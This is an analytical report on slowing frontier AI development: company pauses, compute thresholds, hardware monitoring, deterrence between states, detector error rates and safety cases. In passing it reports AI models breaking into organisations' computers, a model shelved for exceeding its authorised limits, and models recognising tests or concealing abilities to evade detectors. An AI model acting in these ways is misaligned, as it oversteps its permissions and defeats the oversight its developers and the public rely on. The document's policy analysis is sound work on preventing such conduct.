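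The pauses were short, however. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic's delay will probably postpone any dangerous level of ability by less than its own length, because smaller research projects are continuing, as UA.News notes. Six weeks is the minimum, though, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Under the 14-day rule, a company that finishes a frontier model every three months would do its research without the newest model only about 15% of the time, and it could still use the previous one. OpenAI launched new models on 17 November, less than two months after its September pause.

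Commercial motives may also have played a part. Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and a company near the front of the field may gain from rules that newcomers find expensive. That possibility is a reason not to treat the essay as a disinterested judgement of the danger, though it doesn't make the delay less real.

By mid-September the heads of rival companies had publicly told one another that development should slow down. That is close to the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought was missing. These statements produced more action than he had led people to expect, which is evidence for Grace's view, but a pause of a few weeks is a small response to a danger that some of these people think could be catastrophic.

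Competition probably explains more of the shortfall than embarrassment does. Leaving a burning building makes a person safer whatever the others do, but a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and is still exposed to whatever they build. Similarly, KTVU quotes Amodei as calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies which take longer over safety don't fall behind. A law or an enforceable agreement could reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking for a federal law.

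More warning shots might bring such a law closer, or people might get used to them. Between 21 July and 18 September, four companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was hardly worried about fire.

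## Watching chips, computing power and training projects before a model exists

The warnings described so far, from OpenAI's cyber classifications to the attack on Hugging Face, all came from models that already existed. Before training begins, a warning has to come from what a developer needs to build a model, mainly chips, electricity and skilled staff.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give two reasons for regulating these inputs. They would rather limit models according to what the models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas inspectors can measure computing power. They also want governments to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would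 have to control everyone who runs the model as well as everyone who trains a new one.

### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, so sales records from those companies and from the firms that build the chips into servers show where much of the world's AI computing power has gone. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project would have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. But smuggling leaves gaps in these records. The same researchers estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China.

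An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts, not counting the cooling. A site that size needs substations and large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and it gives off a lot of heat. Because a government might try to pass off a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a comparable amount of power, Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all smelters.

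Large projects also involve many people. Only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can contribute to frontier AI, so hiring many of them at once would probably attract attention. Cooling engineers and hardware suppliers also know about a data centre, and any of them might talk to an investigator. Insiders can also reveal what the chips are for, which investigators can't learn from a satellite image.

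An observer who knows how many chips a developer has can work out how large a training run could be. If *N* chips each perform *r* useful operations a second for *t* seconds, the training compute is

C = N × r × t

On optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That is the most training these chips could do in that time, since they may spend some of it serving customers. But the limit applies only to the chips the observer knows about, and a developer can spread a run over several sites.

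Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods would be for one country checking on another:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity monitoring | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | somewhat useful | little use | very useful |
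| 100 | 4 months | little use | little use | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | little use | little use | very useful |

Below about 10,000 chips, the physical signs become faint, so inspectors have to depend more on paperwork and informants. A determined government can falsify a sales record more easily than it can hide a power line.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission may hear about a model before training has finished.

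These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing one. The law covers models that companies place on the European market, so a model that an American or Chinese company uses only internally may fall outside it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP.

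### Why thresholds decay

A fixed threshold catches less every year, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor *g* each year, an ability that takes *C₀* today will take

C = C₀ / gᵗ

after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold fall each year. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, just above the EU threshold. With a sixfold fall it takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

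Sixfold is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. They then had to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of larger training runs, and assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where *k* measures how much extra computing power helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. The models in each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. On average *k* was 0.168, and among frontier models *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

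Small errors in *k* change the estimate a lot, because *k* appears in an exponent. The LLaMA 2 figure alone gives a fourfold fall, while the LLaMA 3.1 figure gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy, and are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure. Their overall range is from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. When they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, they got a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

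| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Needed after two years for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time until it needs less than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | never |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The Commission can change its threshold to keep up, but the estimates are too uncertain for it to know how far or how often to move it. A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

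A steady decline in the computing power needed would at least give regulators time to notice that a threshold was going out of date, but a sudden drop caused by a new design might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

A more capable model may even use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap about as large as a year of progress at the frontier.

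OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, which a threshold based only on pre-training can miss. The AI Act avoids this by also counting the computing power a developer uses to improve a model before release. But someone who downloads a finished model and trains it further starts with most of the work already done. Limits on training also don't cover the computing power a model uses when it runs, and a developer can get better results from the same weights by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies at once.

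Better algorithms also make projects harder to see. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years 1,000 H100s could do in about a month what had taken 10,000 of them nearly four months, and a satellite might miss a site that small. This probably matters more for later developers than for the first to reach a dangerous ability, who is likely to be among those with the most computing power. Watching the largest sites should therefore give a better chance of noticing the project behind the first uncontrollable system than of noticing the projects that copy it.

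### Deterrence between rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, with missiles. The three think a moratorium would be ineffective without verification, but they expect satellites to spot a large state project easily.

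For MAIM to work, a state has to notice a rival's project, recognise that it is close to superintelligence, and be willing to attack it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the plan for having "unclear and unmonitorable red lines". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that the nuclear analogy is limited because great powers may not see each other's progress clearly enough to recognise the critical point before superintelligence arrives.

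In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi points out that projects are visible now partly because nobody is trying very hard to hide them. A state willing to lose some efficiency could spread its chips over many smaller sites. He adds that the threshold for superintelligence is much less clear than the one for a nuclear bomb, so leaders who would have to risk a war to stop a rival might prefer to believe that nothing serious was happening. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though that threshold was clear.

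Telling when a project becomes dangerous seems harder than finding it. A very large data centre is hard to conceal today, but it looks much the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A state that attacked based on satellite images might start a conflict over a harmless project, but if it waited for clearer evidence, it might act too late.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expect states to threaten any project they see as an imminent danger to their survival, and propose measures to keep this impulse from causing instability. Such deterrence needs no agreed threshold, because a government only has to fear that a rival is close, even if that fear may be mistaken.

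### Limits that inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans large training runs instead of waiting to see which ones look dangerous. Their draft agreement sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would see the code, have supervised access to the training data, check that the developer used only approved techniques, and receive checkpoints on request. If a model showed worrying abilities, the coalition's technical body could halt the run.

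Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility that their government had declared to the coalition. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The cut-off is based on the training limits. A cluster of 16 takes about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner below the cut-off couldn't break the ban in a reasonable time.

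Arms control offers some precedent for such inspections. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for on-site inspections, and inspectors carried out hundreds in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. AI chips are harder to monitor than missiles in one respect, because a chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work from one hour to the next. With current chips, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report securely on their own use, even when a hostile government owns them.

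Because better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power, the draft also bans research that would improve frontier models. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but a new algorithm may begin as an idea in somebody's head. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence services and interviews with researchers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

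The draft treats every unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so that inspectors don't have to judge which projects are dangerous. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous project but causes many false alarms. The limit for new models is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model already in use in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept the false alarms because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. In November 2025 they believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that there was no political will to do so.

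### The US–China channel

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to far less. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they announced further talks and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

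In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely reason to use the planned channel. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Neither can warn the other about an incident a company has kept to itself. The public learned of the break-ins by Google's Gemini, for instance, only about four months after they happened.

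The channel was still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports a speech in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a Chinese report that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any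 form of globalist regulation".

An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it comes into use only after something has gone wrong, so it won't warn anyone about a system that doesn't exist yet. As an early step towards their full agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest combining a secure channel with advance notice of major training runs and confidential lists of data centres. Neither government has announced anything like the notices or the lists.

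The rivalry over chips may be making each side's computing power harder to count. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. If China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will be less useful for estimating what it could train.

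### From a large project to a dangerous one

A government with good access to sales records, power data and satellite images can probably notice a very large training project months before a model exists, and estimate how much computing power it could use. Whether the project will produce an uncontrollable system also depends on its algorithms, data, post-training and safeguards, which an outsider mostly can't see.

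Suppose ten projects are equally large and one of them will produce an uncontrollable system. An observer who knows only their size has to give each the same 10% chance. That may justify inspecting all ten, but it gives no reason to stop one and let the others continue. But inspectors who know about a training run in advance can arrange to be there when the developer saves the first checkpoint.

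## How to decide when the detector is known to make mistakes

Tests of that first checkpoint will sometimes be wrong, as will tests of the finished model. Somebody still has to decide whether to continue, and people who agree about most of the evidence disagree about that decision.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training run in 200 would produce an uncontrollable system. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In 20,000 runs, the results would be:

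| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| All runs | 1,090 | 18,910 | 20,000 |

Of the 1,090 flagged runs, 95 are dangerous, so a flagged run has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. Most alarms are false because safe runs are far more common than dangerous ones. Of the 18,910 runs that pass, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.03%.

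That is reassuring about any single run, but less so about a long series. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all of *n* dangerous runs is 0.95ⁿ. For 14 dangerous runs this is 49%, so it is slightly more likely than not to have missed at least one. If one run in 200 is dangerous, it would take about 2,800 runs to include 14 dangerous ones. It could take far fewer once somebody had worked out how to build such a system and others copied it.

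### When to stop

Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to a catastrophe, *L* the cost of the catastrophe, and *S* the expected cost of stopping, including the benefits people lose if the alarm was false. If stopping removes the danger, one should stop when

p × L > S

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *S*/*L*.

If every dangerous run ends in catastrophe unless somebody stops it, stopping after an alarm is worthwhile when the catastrophe would be more than about 11 times as bad as stopping. Stopping after a pass is worthwhile when it would be more than about 3,800 times as bad. The detector affects the decision only when the ratio is between those two figures. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be a million times as bad as stopping should stop every run, whatever the test result, and someone who thinks it would be only five times as bad should stop none.

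A pause that disrupts little needs little evidence to justify it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an alarm rule that OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, for training and testing its more capable models with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing one task for an afternoon disrupts so little that the rule makes sense even if nearly all alerts are false. The monitoring is a greater burden, adding an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. By November OpenAI could also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Abandoning a finished model or halting a whole industry would be a far greater sacrifice than any of these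 measures.

### Why the rule gives no agreed answer

Suppose that stopping a run would delay medical advances by a year, and that those advances would have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. Stopping would then result in 600,000 more deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, stopping saves more lives on average whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 1 in 13,000. A run that has passed the detector still has a 1 in 3,800 chance of being dangerous, so one should stop it despite the clean result.

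But the figure of one dangerous run in 200 was invented, and nobody can replace it with a measured one, because no uncontrollable system has ever existed. Other guesses give quite different results:

| Share of runs that are dangerous | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a pass | Expected deaths if a passed run continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 0.28% | 22 million |
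| 1 in 200 | 8.7% | 0.026% | 2.1 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.9% | 0.0026% | 210,000 |

If one run in 2,000 is dangerous, continuing is expected to cause fewer deaths than stopping. Two people could accept the same test result, rule and value for a human life, yet make opposite decisions because they started with different guesses about how often runs are dangerous.

Stopping may also fail to remove the danger. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would build an equally dangerous system anyway, stopping prevents only a tenth of the expected deaths. With one dangerous run in 200, that is 210,000 lives, again fewer than would be lost to the delay. The *p* in the rule should therefore be the amount by which stopping lowers the probability of catastrophe. That amount depends on what rivals would do, which is why arguments about pausing often turn to China.

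A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misses 5% of dangerous runs and their errors are independent, both miss the same run only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of missing at least one of 14 dangerous runs falls from 51% to about 3%. If either detector can stop a run, false alarms rise from 5% to 9.75% of safe runs. But a model that conceals an ability may fool both detectors, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

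A false alarm is easier to correct than a missed detection. A company can restart a run that it stopped by mistake, but people might never regain control of a system they had wrongly let through. Yampolskiy cites the view that we may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation, and thinks there is little risk that people who stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. This difference is a good reason to accept many false alarms. But stopping can also do permanent harm, because people may die waiting for a treatment that the pause delays.

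### Prohibition until somebody shows that it is safe

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports doing so. Under this policy, a project without evidence of safety does not go ahead, so nobody has to detect danger in it first.

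The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt gives perhaps the best reason for such a policy in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece from before GPT-5. He argues that any safety measure will be only probabilistic, and that a superintelligence would exploit even a small gap. If he is right, the calculations above are too optimistic, because the 5% miss rate comes from systems already tested, and a system that looked for the detector's weak points could make a miss almost certain.

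Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the standard depends on how the technology develops. Even Yampolskiy thought safety research might be better than nothing. He told Hunt it could raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill along these lines in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations exist. A national ban would do little about foreign projects, though, and an international ban would depend on detecting secret projects by their chips and electricity use, a method that also misses some.

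### Proceeding unless a model crosses a threshold

Company frameworks let development continue unless tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deploying a model rated High, and also while developing one rated Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the company policies it compares also set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate. The advantage of this approach is that it concentrates safeguards on the models that seem to need them.

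In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster from building AI is not fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

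This policy depends heavily on the detector, because a missed ability leads to release by default. The companies make an exception for the most extreme case, fully autonomous self-improvement. In September OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI's position on that one activity is close to the prohibitionists'.

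### Proceeding without binding limits

Some people think the danger is too remote to justify limits now. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects scenarios in which AI progress suddenly accelerates. It compares planning beyond the next stage of AI to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and argues that people will be better able to prepare for what follows if and when AI becomes far more advanced. This argument is strong if progress is gradual, because waiting then brings better information at little risk, but it fails if most of the acceleration happens after the last good opportunity to act.

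Others put more weight on the cost of regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments, but the makers of many small custom models can't. That is a good reason to exempt small models, at least those that pose little danger, but it has little bearing on whether the largest ones are safe.

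In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take a position between this and the threshold policy. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their plan does little harm if the danger never comes, but it relies on the need becoming clear in time.

### Safety cases

A safety case moves the burden of proof from those who suspect danger to the developer. If evidence is missing, the model is held back, whereas a threshold would let it through. A program verifier that rejects anything it can't prove safe works in a similar way. But a safety case accepts evidence short of proof, so it can pass a dangerous system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

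The method comes from older safety-critical industries, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted it to AI. A developer first describes the whole system, including the software and people around the models. It lists outcomes it must prevent, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about where the system will run. It then argues that no part of the system is likely to cause those outcomes, either alone or in combination with the others. There are four kinds of argument it can use:

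- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but the restrictions around it prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their models improved. OpenAI has probably lost the inability argument for hacking, because it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, because it is less certain of a model's alignment then. It relies more on alignment once staff and customers give the model wider access. This is a move from control towards trustworthiness, the argument that is weakened most when a model can recognise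 tests.

Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while a system is in use as an example of an acceptable risk. In the invented case, a run that passed the detector would meet this standard if one run in 200 were dangerous, but not if one in 20 were. The standard also has to account for the number of systems, because if 700 systems each carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 50%. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes, and want critics to present a "risk case" against the developer, as in a trial. Auditors would keep checking after approval and could withdraw it.

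OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 proposed safety cases as a goal for frontier training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling them an "aspirational north star" and reports its concession that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for good results, and not the use of finished models. They advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review, which it still runs itself, before each move from research to internal use and then to release.

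In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases can do this job yet. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement under pressure from companies, and might give dangerous projects "a stamp of approval".

Westover also imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks it would be a mistake to stop only when the box gave a warning, because a spy could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before anyone deployed it. Rivals would also be less likely to believe companies that promised to stop later. He would rather slow AI research now, for example by barring companies from using models in that research until the models are six months old.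 This avoids having to judge each model, but it would delay many harmless ones.

### How the commitments have held

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The stopping rule partly supports this change, since a company that stops alone may remove little of the risk. But the change also means that the commitment lapses when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

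In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can't tell whether the alarm was true, because an unreleased model can't cause the harm that would confirm it. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale about seven weeks after the report, so the commercial sacrifice was fairly short.

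*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. His estimates have wide margins of error. He favours a much longer slowdown.

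News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold in OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested defining thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to pre-training loss. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

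### Outside evaluators and audits

A company that decides whether its own alarm is false has a conflict of interest. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people really trust the industry, or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Outside evaluators with their own methods could also be less likely to repeat the company's mistakes, provided they don't depend on its tests or its choice of evidence.

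Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants a law requiring every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports all of this but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature.

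Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says Anthropic's lobbying has not matched the essay. The only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now promises to make a stronger law one of his top priorities.

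Ya Libnan notes that Congress had passed nothing by the beginning of December, eleven weeks after his first essay. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the illustrative lead time of seven or eight months from METR's November figures were right, the first audit would come several months too late.
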